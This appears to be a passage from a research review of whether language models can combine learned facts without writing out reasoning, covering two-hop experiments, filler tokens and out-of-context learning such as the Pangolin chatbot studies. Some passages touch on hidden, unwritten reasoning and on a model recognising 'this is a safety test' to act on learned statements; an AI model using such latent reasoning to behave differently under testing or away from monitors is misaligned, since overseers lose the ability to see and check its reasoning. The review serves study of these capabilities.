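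Zhang and his co-authors tested whether the upper layers really do so little. For single facts, a linear formula predicted the network's final state almost perfectly from its state after layer 5. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions, which still required a lookup in the upper layers.

They also blocked "birthplace" from attending to "Hay" in layers 6 to 8. This hardly affected accuracy on single facts, because the network had already used that information in its lower layers. In two-hop questions, blocking "birthplace" from attending to "spouse" in the same layers reduced accuracy almost to zero. Blocking attention in the lower layers instead reduced accuracy more on single facts than on two-hop questions.

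If this explanation is right, teaching the upper layers the missing facts should repair the network, and it did. The team collected internal representations of entities and relations at layer 5 and used them to train layers 6 to 8 on the out-of-distribution facts. Between rounds, they continued ordinary training so the network would keep its other abilities. They added no new two-hop examples.

Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the network had previously failed. The extra training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 3.5 million steps and 263 hours for the original network. This repair is the strongest evidence for the explanation because it changes only what should be missing if the explanation is right. But it requires knowing where the network represents the bridge entity, which is much easier to find in an eight-layer network trained on symbols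 than in a large language model.

### Running the same layers twice

Another solution is to use the layers that store the fact for both lookups. Zhang and his co-authors gave the upper four layers the same parameters as the lower four, so the network ran the same four layers twice. They call this a looped architecture. The network learns "Hay, birthplace" in its first four layers and can use that fact in the second pass, after it has found Hay.

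The looped network correctly answered 97% of questions with an out-of-distribution second fact and 84% of those in which both facts were out-of-distribution. An appendix to the paper gives 60% rather than 84% when both facts were out-of-distribution, and 80% rather than 97% when only the first was. Both sets of figures are a large improvement over the ordinary network.

Looping also made the two representations of Hay more alike, producing the match that Balesni and his co-authors thought was missing. The team compared the network's state at "spouse" after layer 5 with its state after layer 1 when "Hay" was the input. On a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one.

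Storing the facts in both halves is not enough without this match. In another experiment, the team left the halves separate but also trained the upper half on every fact, feeding it the word embeddings directly. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was out-of-distribution, but it fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was, and it was only about 4% when both were. Training the two halves entirely separately on the single facts raised accuracy to 25% when only the first fact was out-of-distribution and 15% when both were, still far below the looped network.

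The method also worked on text derived from Wikidata, a database of real-world facts. When both facts were out-of-distribution, a looped GPT-style network answered 66% of the questions correctly and a Llama-style one 62%. The number of layers also mattered, because a looped network with only four layers answered about 10% of such questions correctly on the symbolic data. These networks are much smaller than commercial models, and the researchers trained them from scratch, so the result is better evidence about the cause of the failure than about how to fix a finished model.

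### Teaching the network that Hay is Hay

A simpler way to connect the two representations is to add training examples in which the input and the correct output are both "Hay". Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, call these examples identity bridges. They trained networks on single facts and identity bridges, with no two-hop examples, and then tested them on two-hop questions.

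In the simplest version, with one first relation and one second relation, several types of transformer answered almost perfectly with identity bridges and failed without them. When only some bridge entities had identity bridges, accuracy closely followed the share that did.

However, the networks seem to have learned to go straight from Russ to Showing without looking anything up twice. Lin and his co-authors explain this with a one-layer network that gives equal attention to every input. Its score for a possible answer is the sum of the scores that the inputs give it:

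score(Showing) = *W*(Russ, Showing) + *W*(spouse, Showing) + *W*(birthplace, Showing)

The relations mainly determine whether the answer is a person or a city, so Russ must give Showing a higher score than it gives other cities. Training on the marriage raises the score that Russ gives to Hay, but doesn't involve Showing. Training on the birthplace and the identity bridge makes Hay give high scores to both Showing and Hay.

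Training also tends to produce solutions in which different inputs share the same pattern of scores. Hay gets a high score when the input is either Russ or Hay, so the high score that Showing gets for Hay tends to carry over to Russ. Lin and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, this is enough for the network to answer every two-hop question correctly when there are many entities. They also prove that the network fails without the identity bridges.

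The direct link becomes less reliable when each person has several relations. If the network has also learned who Russ's boss and teacher are, it may link Russ to the birthplaces of all three people, and it must still select the right one. As the number of first relations rose from one to nine, accuracy fell across the architectures the team tested. In GPT-2, stronger weight decay or smaller initial parameters restored much of the lost accuracy. These changes also moved the internal state for "Russ's spouse" closer to the state for "Hay", which suggests that the networks were doing something more like a real first lookup.

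### When are identity bridges necessary?

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proves that identity bridges are necessary in a simplified network with one attention layer and one further layer. The network is trained on the marriages, birthplaces and identity bridges, and each relation has its own symbol. Both "Russ, spouse" and "Hay, identity" have to produce "Hay", so training gives Russ and Hay similar internal representations. What the network then learns about Hay's birthplace carries over to Russ.

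Under the theorem's conditions, the network makes no test errors when training includes identity bridges. Without them, its error rate is 1 − 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of chains of facts, which is no better than guessing. The conditions include small initial parameters, a large internal representation and training the two layers in turn. GPT-2 gave almost the same result in experiments, reaching 99.7% accuracy with identity bridges and 0% without them.

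The test differs slightly from an ordinary two-hop question, though, because it doesn't mention the spouse. It gives the network "Russ, birthplace" and counts "Showing" as correct, even though the literal question is where Russ was born. A network that passes has learned to treat Russ as Hay, which would be a mistake if it also had to know Russ's own birthplace.

The theorem also concerns networks trained without two-hop examples. Wang's networks learned to combine in-distribution facts without identity bridges because their training data included two-hop examples. Identity bridges are therefore necessary in the theorem's training setup, but not every transformer needs to see "Hay is Hay" before it can answer a question about Russ's spouse.

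Venuto and Venuto tried identity bridges on a harder set of questions and found that they did not help. Their network learned the training data but answered none of the two-hop questions correctly, whether the facts were in-distribution or out-of-distribution. As in the other two studies, the training data contained no two-hop examples.

| Study | First relations | Second relations | First relation named in test | Accuracy with identity bridges |
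|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 to 9 | 1 | Yes | Near 100% with one first relation, lower with more |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | No | 99.7% in GPT-2 |
| Venuto and Venuto | 20 | 20 | Yes | 0% |

Twenty relations in each position give 400 possible two-hop questions about each person. A direct link from Russ to a single answer helps little, because the right answer depends on both relations. In Lin's data, the people, bridge entities and answers were also separate sets, so the network could use the relation to determine which set to choose from. In Venuto and Venuto's data, any entity could appear in any position. They call their experiment a conceptual adaptation of Lin's method, so it is not a failed replication.

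They had more success with training examples that put a meaningless placeholder before a single fact, so that "Hay, birthplace" became "placeholder, Hay, birthplace". This moved the relation to the position it occupies in a two-hop question. When they added such examples for all the facts and kept the two-hop examples built from in-distribution facts, the network learned to answer every question about out-of-distribution facts in a set with 200 entities. With 2,000 entities, accuracy improved but had not reached 100% when training ended.

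The new format did not work when only the out-of-distribution facts were written in it, or when the two-hop examples were removed. The network apparently has to learn from the in-distribution facts that the new format and the two-hop questions require the same lookup, and can then apply that lookup to other facts in the new format. This would explain why moving a fact to the right position is not enough.

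### Do the lookups follow the order of the layers?

The explanations so far assume that a network finds the bridge entity first and the answer in later layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this for longer chains. The researchers studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on real-world questions from MQuAKE that required combining two, three or four facts. They took the network's internal state at different layers, inserted it into a prompt asking for a description, and checked which entities the resulting text named.

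The table shows the average earliest layer at which each entity became readable in Llama. These are the unfiltered results for questions the model answered correctly.

| Facts in the chain | First bridge entity, read at the subject's name | Final answer, read at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

For two-fact questions, the bridge entity became readable well before the answer, as the usual account predicts, but for four-fact questions the answer became readable first. Liu and her co-authors call this reversed order layer-order inversion and found that it was more common in longer chains.

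They conclude that a network does not always work through a chain one fact at a time. In their account, shallow layers retrieve many possible facts at once, using both the question's wording and the entity it names, and later attention layers select the answer. A network may therefore have an early guess at the final answer without having found every bridge entity. Disrupting shallow states near the end of the question harmed GPT-J's answers more than disrupting states at the subject's name. In Llama, the effect near the end of the question was much weaker.

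An early readable answer doesn't show that the network derived it, though. A question that ends by asking for a country's official language may make "English" readable before the network has identified the country. Real-world questions also allow other shortcuts. Liu and her co-authors describe the early signal as similar to intuition and call their interpretation a hypothesis.

They also looked at questions that the models got wrong despite knowing every fact. For Llama, these made up 41% of the two-fact questions whose component facts it knew (420 of 1,029) and 59% of the four-fact questions (397 of 672). In these cases, facts from later in the chain were harder to read in the shallow layers, and the answer often did not stand out in the deeper ones. They suggest that back-patching may work by strengthening this early recall, rather than by giving the network more time for a second lookup.

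They found no inversion in two-fact questions, so their results do not contradict Zhang's explanation of two-fact questions. But the results make it risky to assume that a large model handles a longer chain by repeating the same procedure. There is also evidence that models combine direct links with real intermediate steps. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that found both in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

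### Which explanations fit the mixed cases?

Llama could sometimes combine the invented fact that Nadia's favorite language is Scala with a real fact about Scala. Balesni and his co-authors did not explain this, but Zhang's results suggest an explanation. The real fact comes second, and Llama's later layers may have learned during pretraining to retrieve it from an internal representation of Scala. Nadia's question would then resemble those with an out-of-distribution first fact and an in-distribution second fact, which Zhang's network answered correctly more than 80% of the time. The questions about the held-out couples resemble those in which both facts are out-of-distribution, which Zhang's network almost never answered correctly.

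Llama's accuracy of about 20% is much lower than 80%, possibly because pretraining gave it this kind of practice with only some of the real facts. The familiarity of the bridge entity probably matters too. In Zhang's data, each entity was the subject of 20 facts and the answer to about 20 others, and the network still needed a long time to represent it consistently.

This would also help explain why Feng's model, unlike Zhang's small network, could use a new fact about a mayor in the second position. The bridge entity was a well-known city, and the later layers may already have been able to look up facts about it. Fine-tuning would then only have had to add one more fact where the network could use it. The storage-order explanation is compatible with this, since new facts worked best in the second position when Feng's team trained only the last eight layers.

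Identity bridges are a less convincing explanation of the difference. Lin and his co-authors point out that pretraining teaches models to repeat words, which may supply the missing connection between a word as output and the same word as input. But Llama also had this ability when it failed on Russ and Hay, since "Hay" is an ordinary English word that it could presumably repeat.

Their other finding is harder to dismiss. They fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as a prompt that names a novel and asks for a birthplace without mentioning the author. After fine-tuning, the models assigned a higher probability to the author's birthplace, especially for questions they had learned to answer correctly. This could mean that fine-tuning creates a direct link from the novel to the city, although the models might also have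 guessed that the prompt was about the author.

The model could have learned a similar direct link from Nadia to facts about Scala. Balesni and his co-authors fine-tuned a separate model on each of their 17 datasets, so each model learned only one new relation for each invented person, which is when Lin's direct links work best. Such a link would still depend on both facts, because nothing else connects Nadia to Scala's creator, but the model would not have to do two lookups when answering. Teaching one model several facts about Nadia, such as her favorite language, employer and country of birth, would help distinguish direct links from two lookups. If the model relied on direct links, its accuracy should fall as the number of facts grew.

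## Can recent large models combine facts from pretraining without writing?

Some recent large models can combine some kinds of facts from pretraining without writing out any steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of one set of two-hop questions about the real world this way, while OpenAI's much older GPT-4 answered 9.7%.

Because these facts come from pretraining, a model may have memorized the answers. Researchers have tried to rule this out by looking inside the network for signs of two lookups, by discarding questions whose answers could have been in the training data, and by writing questions so odd that nobody is likely to have answered them.

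### Looking for two lookups inside Llama 2

In early 2024, Yang and colleagues studied how models processed questions rather than whether they answered correctly. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

To detect the first lookup, the researchers applied the logit lens at the last word of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer referred to him. If the model works out who the singer is, his name should be more probable with the original wording. With the song changed, this held for 71% of prompts at the best layer of the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

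For the second lookup, they compared the model's output for the two-hop prompt with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They scored how similar the two probability distributions, *p*₂ and *p*₁, were:

consistency = −½ *H*(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½ *H*(*p*₁, *p*₂)

*H* is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives a low probability to words that are likely under the other. The consistency score falls as *H* rises, so a higher score means more similar outputs. The comparison works even if the model is wrong about who Wonder's mother is. The team nudged the internal state in the direction that made "Stevie Wonder" more probable and checked whether consistency rose. At the best layer, it rose for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

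In the smallest model, both signs appeared together for at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely by prompt type. The evidence for both lookups was strong for up to 23% of the types, such as prompts that identify a country by its national anthem.

The first lookup became clearer as the models grew, but the second did not. At the time this suggested that larger models would not automatically get better at combining facts. The method may underestimate the larger models, though, because it changes one layer at a time and a lookup could be spread over several.

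### Removing questions the model could have memorized

In their next study, Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on the 7,232 questions that remained after their search of public documents. For each model, they reported the percentage it answered correctly among questions whose two facts it knew. This percentage is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

They also removed questions that a model could answer from a clue, such as the name of a person or university that suggests the country, as "University of Washington" does. They then tested each model on versions of the question with the key information missing. Asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the actress Turid Balke was born, one model correctly answered Einstein. But it also answered Einstein when the prompt was cut to "in the year", with no mention of Balke, so its correct answer to the full question didn't count.

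The results for the two best models depended almost entirely on the bridge entity.

| | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the dataset | 166 | 6,975 | 7,232 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall figures are low mainly because the intermediate answer is a year in 96% of the questions. If it had been a country in half of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45%. The overall score therefore depends more on which questions survived the filter than on any general ability.

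To check whether the successes with countries were memorized answers that the filter missed, the team searched Google's index of about 400 billion documents and removed every country question whose first and last items appeared together anywhere. Only five models had enough questions left to score, and their scores fell by an average of 3% of their original value. Missed documents are therefore an unlikely explanation. The filters do matter in general, because models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without them.

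Yang and her co-authors speculate that pretraining texts combine facts about countries with other facts more often than they do facts about years. This would fit the results from the small networks, which could use a fact in two-hop examples only after training on other two-hop examples that included it. They also found that in Mistral 7B, a small open model, the bridge entity was easier to read from the internal states when it was a country than when it was a year.

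When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, its score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the type of bridge entity mattered much less. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's remaining failures, 96% came from writing down the wrong bridge entity. Telling Claude to think step by step "only internally" did not help. It scored 6.1% with that instruction.

The cleanest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a weaker model whose developers published all of its training text in order, along with 557 snapshots taken during pretraining. Researchers could therefore be sure that the first and last items of a question had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 questions for which OLMo knew both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, in 12 cases only after it had learned both facts. These numbers are small, and with 557 snapshots a model has many chances to be right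 once by luck. Still, the order of events is what one would expect if OLMo had begun to combine the facts.

### Commercial models on everyday trivia

Balesni and colleagues tested a broader range of models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on real-world questions that Biran and colleagues had compiled. One question was who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians. Balesni's team counted only questions for which a model knew both facts, and dropped those it could still answer when they left out the band or the record label.

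Many models failed in most categories of question when they did not write out steps, though the gap between answering with and without written steps may be shrinking as models grow. Balesni and his co-authors did not search training documents, so a model could have memorized who founded The Centurians' label from an article about the band instead of combining two facts. The successes are therefore weaker evidence than the failures.

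### Odd questions for newer models

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote questions that nobody would have a reason to ask, so that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers. One is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Writers have no reason to mention radon in a document about Tesla, so a model probably hasn't learned a direct link between them.

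Greenblatt generated the questions from templates. Each question starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The next step uses that number to find an element, the state that was the nth to join the union, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus the number. Further steps lead from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from a prize winner to a date of birth. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state that was nth to join the union, where n is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

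He took several precautions against guessing and shortcuts:

- Every template has many possible answers, so a model that always gives the most common one is right less than 5% of the time. The same applies to the intermediate answers.
- He left out steps that a model could treat as a single familiar phrase. "The 17th US president" is so common a way of introducing Andrew Johnson that it works almost like his name.
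- No question uses the same type of step twice, which rules out asking for the element with the atomic number of oxygen.

Greenblatt also checked that the questions were answerable. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it got 96.8% of them right and 99.7% of the individual steps right, so missing knowledge can explain few of its failures without writing. The main weakness is that the questions all come from a limited set of templates. Greenblatt did not search training data for the pairs of items, but a model seems unlikely to have read about Tesla and radon together.

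Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. GPT-4's three-hop score was no better than guessing, and no model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

In most of these questions, the bridge entity is a number, as in the year questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o failed. The two datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but Gemini 3 Pro's 60% suggests progress on a kind of question that used to be very hard for models.

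Accuracy still depends on which facts the questions use. On a smaller set of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's unexpectedly fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, a category the smaller set left out.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include gains from filler tokens, which are meaningless text placed between the question and the answer. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300. The model writes nothing before answering, so the filler contains no intermediate steps.

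Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a similar effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In their two-hop task, the model has to recall a name, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, and give its last letter. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46 | 60 |
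| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3, last letter | 61 | 70 |
| Kimi K2, last letter | 69 | 75 |

The scores on the last-letter task are not comparable with those on the other tasks. There are only 26 letters, and some are much more common at the end of a name, so guessing succeeds more often.

The network processes every token in the prompt, so adding filler tokens lets it run lookups at more positions and use the results at later ones. But a filler token such as "57" is the same whatever those lookups return, so it cannot carry a result back to the bottom layer as a written "Hay" can.

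Brauer and her co-authors found that filler helped only when it came after the question, and that scrambled sequences helped less than dots or ordinary counting. Qwen 3, another large open model, improved only from 43% to 47% on the last-letter task. The gains were much larger on some other tasks. On small systems of equations, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61%. The team also recovered many of the intermediate values from the network's internal states.

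A model can also supply its own filler. Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, produced filler in 71% of attempts when told not to reason in words and shown examples. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

This ability seems to be fairly new. According to Brauer and colleagues, a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with periods in commercial models and found that the periods didn't help. A later study by Pfau and colleagues got small transformers to use such filler, but only with training designed for it.

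Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler in Greenblatt's tests. Repetition may help because a transformer processes "What element has atomic number" before it reaches the mention of Tesla. When the question repeats, it can process those words with the whole question in its context.

### Did Gemini reason in secret?

Gemini's scores may be too high, because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt started each answer for the model so that it would go straight to the result, showed it 20 solved examples, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. But he accessed Gemini through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different developers' models. If OpenRouter sometimes failed to return reasoning that had taken place, he could have counted answers that used reasoning as correct.

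He puts the chance of a serious overestimate at a bit less than 10%. He limited responses to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning, and raising the limit hardly changed the results. Gemini also did no better than chance on four-hop questions, which it should have solved easily if it had been reasoning in writing. The unusual setup could also have made the model perform worse, so the results might instead be an underestimate.

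### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao hypothesized that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. He set up questions about this on Manifold, a prediction market. The easier one was whether models could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). The harder one was whether they could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead).

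Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got the easier question right in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, and Opus 4.5 failed every time. He concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes.

The easier question is a weaker test because neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can find 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them. In the harder question, the model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Both questions had also been public since 2023, so a model could have seen them and their answers in training.

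Greenblatt's results on new questions of the same kinds avoid that problem. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on the easier kind and 7.3% on the harder kind, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%. Gemini's 36% is well below its 80% on Gao's own question, a gap Greenblatt attributes to luck or to the cube being an unusually easy fact. The evidence for the easier claim is strong, but the evidence for the harder one is limited to one model succeeding on about a third of similar questions.

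### Is it the chain or the recall that fails?

Every model Greenblatt tested failed on four-hop questions, but the length of the chain cannot be the only reason. When he gave Opus 4.5 tables in the prompt listing all the facts for each step, and repeated the problem and tables, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It can therefore follow four steps in one forward pass when it only has to match text. Having to recall each fact from its parameters makes the task much harder, perhaps because recall uses up more layers.

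Smaller models can struggle even with the chain. *Physics of Language Models* trained several types of network with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, then gave them the test with three birth years in the prompt. The largest transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage with 500 tokens of background text added. Other wordings and network designs did not make the models reliable. Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size, beat chance when its prompt contained the facts about eleven couples, so the result may depend on how a model is trained.

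### Real steps and shortcuts in one model

High accuracy on unusual questions makes it likely that a model combines facts, but it doesn't show how. Balesni and colleagues report that Jack Lindsey's team found both two-step paths and shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team used attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a network influence each other and the final answer.

If a shortcut and a two-step path both favor the same answer, a correct reply doesn't show which mattered more. A model could then do well on famous people and badly on obscure ones, even if it can take two steps equally well for both, because only the famous ones come with shortcuts. Greenblatt's questions are useful partly because they offer so few shortcuts.

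### What this means for newly taught facts

Gemini's success with Tesla and radon is consistent with the failure with Russ and Hay, because the number 86 and the element radon appear in many documents and in many roles, while Hay had very little of the exposure that the small networks needed. Models may therefore get better at combining facts from pretraining and still fail to combine two facts they have just learned from separate documents.

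The two results also come from different models. The largest model in the experiment with invented couples was GPT-4o, which also did poorly on real-world year questions. Gemini 3 Pro might do better than GPT-4o on Russ and Hay, but its score on Greenblatt's questions doesn't establish that. The direct test would be to take a model that does well on Greenblatt's questions, fine-tune it on the 693 couples, and then ask it where the spouses in the held-out group were born.

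The figures also don't show what the newest models can do. The most recent models Greenblatt tested were Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, and Brauer and her co-authors tested only open models. Stronger models would probably score higher on Greenblatt's questions, though Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

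## Does knowledge taught as statements change behavior only when the model reasons in writing?

Statements learned in training can change a model's behavior even when it writes no reasoning, mainly when the prompt names what the statement is about. If the model first has to work out which assistant it is, or what situation it is in, it tends to act on the statement weakly or not at all unless it can write the connection down. This answer is provisional because few experiments directly compare behavior with and without written reasoning, and those that do used models smaller or older than the current best.

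### Two routes from a statement to an action

Suppose a model was trained on text stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers every question in German. If a prompt asks how Pangolin would reply to "What's the weather like today?", the model only has to recall one fact about a name in the prompt, which is the direct route.

If the prompt mentions only "Latent's AI assistant", the model has to recall that the company Latent makes Pangolin, and then what Pangolin does. This is the composition route, and Pangolin is the bridge entity. A deployed model has a similar task when it must connect "I am Pangolin" or "this is a safety test" to a statement about what Pangolin does in safety tests.

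The two-hop experiments suggest how well each case should work without written steps.

| Facts the model needs | Example | Result of the closest two-hop experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One new fact | The prompt names Pangolin | Almost perfect recall |
| A new fact, then a familiar one | A new name for Paris, then the food of Paris | About 20% correct for Nadia and Scala |
| A familiar fact, then a new one | The model's own well-known name, then a new statement about that name | Better than guessing for the invented mayors |
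| Two new facts | Latent makes Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German | Chance for Russ and Hay |

Written reasoning should therefore help least when the prompt names Pangolin and most when both facts are new. Acting on a statement is harder than answering a trivia question, though, because the model has to carry out the instruction as well as recall it. But it may need to recall the instruction only once, since after it has written "Es ist", the obvious continuation is more German.

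### Chatbots that the model has only read about

In an early experiment on this question, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including Pangolin. Aardvark gives a country's calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of a word, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training documents contained no examples of these behaviors. The researchers then asked each chatbot 100 questions and scored whether the model behaved as described.

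They first trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Paraphrasing even a tenth of the documents raised the score above the untrained model's.

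Another experiment added 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behavior. This raised the score to 37% with paraphrases but did not help without them.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. The largest GPT-3 model scored 100% as Quokka, 70% as Raccoon and 60% as Aardvark, but 0% as Pangolin. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions in response to new prompts but were much worse at acting on them, so the failures were not mainly due to missing facts.

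To test composition, the team taught the models two other ways to refer to each chatbot, such as "Latent's AI assistant" or "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". The documents that linked these phrases to Pangolin never mentioned German. When the prompt used these phrases instead of the name, the best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%, compared with an average of about 23% on the direct tasks.

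Most scores on the composition task were close to zero, except for answering in German, which GPT-3 models did for most questions when given one particular prompt. Berglund and colleagues argue that the models could not have done this without combining documents. If they are right, this result is a partial exception to the complete failure that Balesni's team later found with invented couples. But a general habit of answering in German would produce the same score, so it would help to know how often the same models replied in German when the prompt described one of the other chatbots.

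### Did written reasoning help the chatbots?

The team compared plain prompts, which did not lead the models to reason in writing, with prompts that sometimes did. They read ten answers per task for each plain prompt and found no written reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy on the direct tasks for GPT-3 models, from largest to smallest.

| Model | Prompt with a "thinking" line | "How would Pangolin respond?" | Plain prompt 1 | Plain prompt 2 |
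|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 42 | 34 | 29 | 37 |
| curie | 20 | 19 | 16 | 29 |
| babbage | 18 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| ada | 14 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The first two prompts sometimes produced reasoning but had no significant advantage, as one would expect if the knowledge changes behavior directly, without written reasoning. The "thinking" prompt did best for three of the four models, but the training demonstrations used the same format, so familiarity with it could explain the lead.

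Reasoning prompts gave no significant advantage on the composition tasks either, which goes against the prediction. However, the prompts only sometimes produced reasoning, so they were a weak test of its effect. These were also base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason before answering. I would not conclude much about current models from this result.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a statement can matter even if the model rarely acts on it. The team trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens those that earn a high score. The model had to review films as Pangolin. The score was

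*R* = sentiment + 10 × German

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and German is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the prompt mentioned German. One version of the model had read the descriptions of Pangolin, and a control version had read the same documents without them.

The control model never discovered the bonus and ended with an average score of about 0.95. The model trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average score reached 9.16. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes gives, and the descriptions apparently made German replies just common enough to be reinforced. The demonstrations in this experiment had no "thinking" line, so that the model would not learn to write out its reasoning. Later, the model also began to answer in German under other chatbots' names, though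 far less often.

### Programs that the model has read but never run

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) provide a more useful comparison in *Programming by Backprop*, because they tested newer models on both routes with and without written steps. They taught models short Python programs with invented names, then asked for a program's output without showing the code. For example, the program Blaankle doubles a number and removes any minus sign, so the right answer for −3 is 6.

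The training used two kinds of loss:

*L*(statement) = −ln *p*(code | name)

*L*(execution) = −ln *p*(output | name, input)

The statement loss falls as the model gets better at reciting the code, and the second loss falls as it gets better at running the code. The statement loss doesn't include outputs, so minimizing it doesn't directly train the model to run the code.

The team therefore trained the model in two stages. It first saw 100 programs with examples of their inputs and outputs, from which it could learn how code relates to behavior. It then saw only the code of 100 other programs, and the team tested it on those. After both stages, Qwen3-14B answered 37% of the test questions correctly. Training on either stage alone gave low or negligible scores. The demonstrations of other chatbots helped GPT-3 in much the same way.

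Models could run these programs without writing out any steps, but less accurately than when they wrote the steps out. Larger models were better at answering immediately. This is the direct route, because the question names the program and the model needs only one stored description.

The team also built programs out of other programs. Blorp, for instance, runs Snurg on a number and then runs Zibble on the result. To answer without written steps, a model has to recall what Blorp does, recall both of the other programs and run them in the right order. The smaller models failed at this, and GPT-4o had only limited success.

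These results broadly match the predictions. A model can use one learned statement in an immediate answer, but it nearly always needs written reasoning to combine several. GPT-4o's limited success is again better than the Russ and Hay experiment would suggest, since the programs were new to it. Its training included solved examples of other combined programs, but the training on Russ and Hay also included solved examples.

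Writing may help partly by making the arithmetic easier. A model that has to double a number, subtract another and take a remainder will often do better with written steps even if the code is in its prompt. To measure how much writing helps with recall, one would have to subtract the improvement it gives when the code is in the prompt.

Most instructions that matter for a model's behavior are written in ordinary language. The models learned programs less well from English descriptions than from code, but the gap was smaller for larger models.

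In a separate test, the team taught models the rules of 100 artificial grammars and asked for sentences that obeyed them. The models answered immediately and wrote valid sentences far more often than random word choice would, although they had never seen an example sentence from those grammars. However, each word a model writes goes back into its input, so the model had a record of its place in the sentence, much as written steps would provide.

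### A city that no document names

A model can also act without written reasoning on something that no training document states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places labeled only with codes such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document identified it. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from Paris, so the model couldn't just pick the nearest one.

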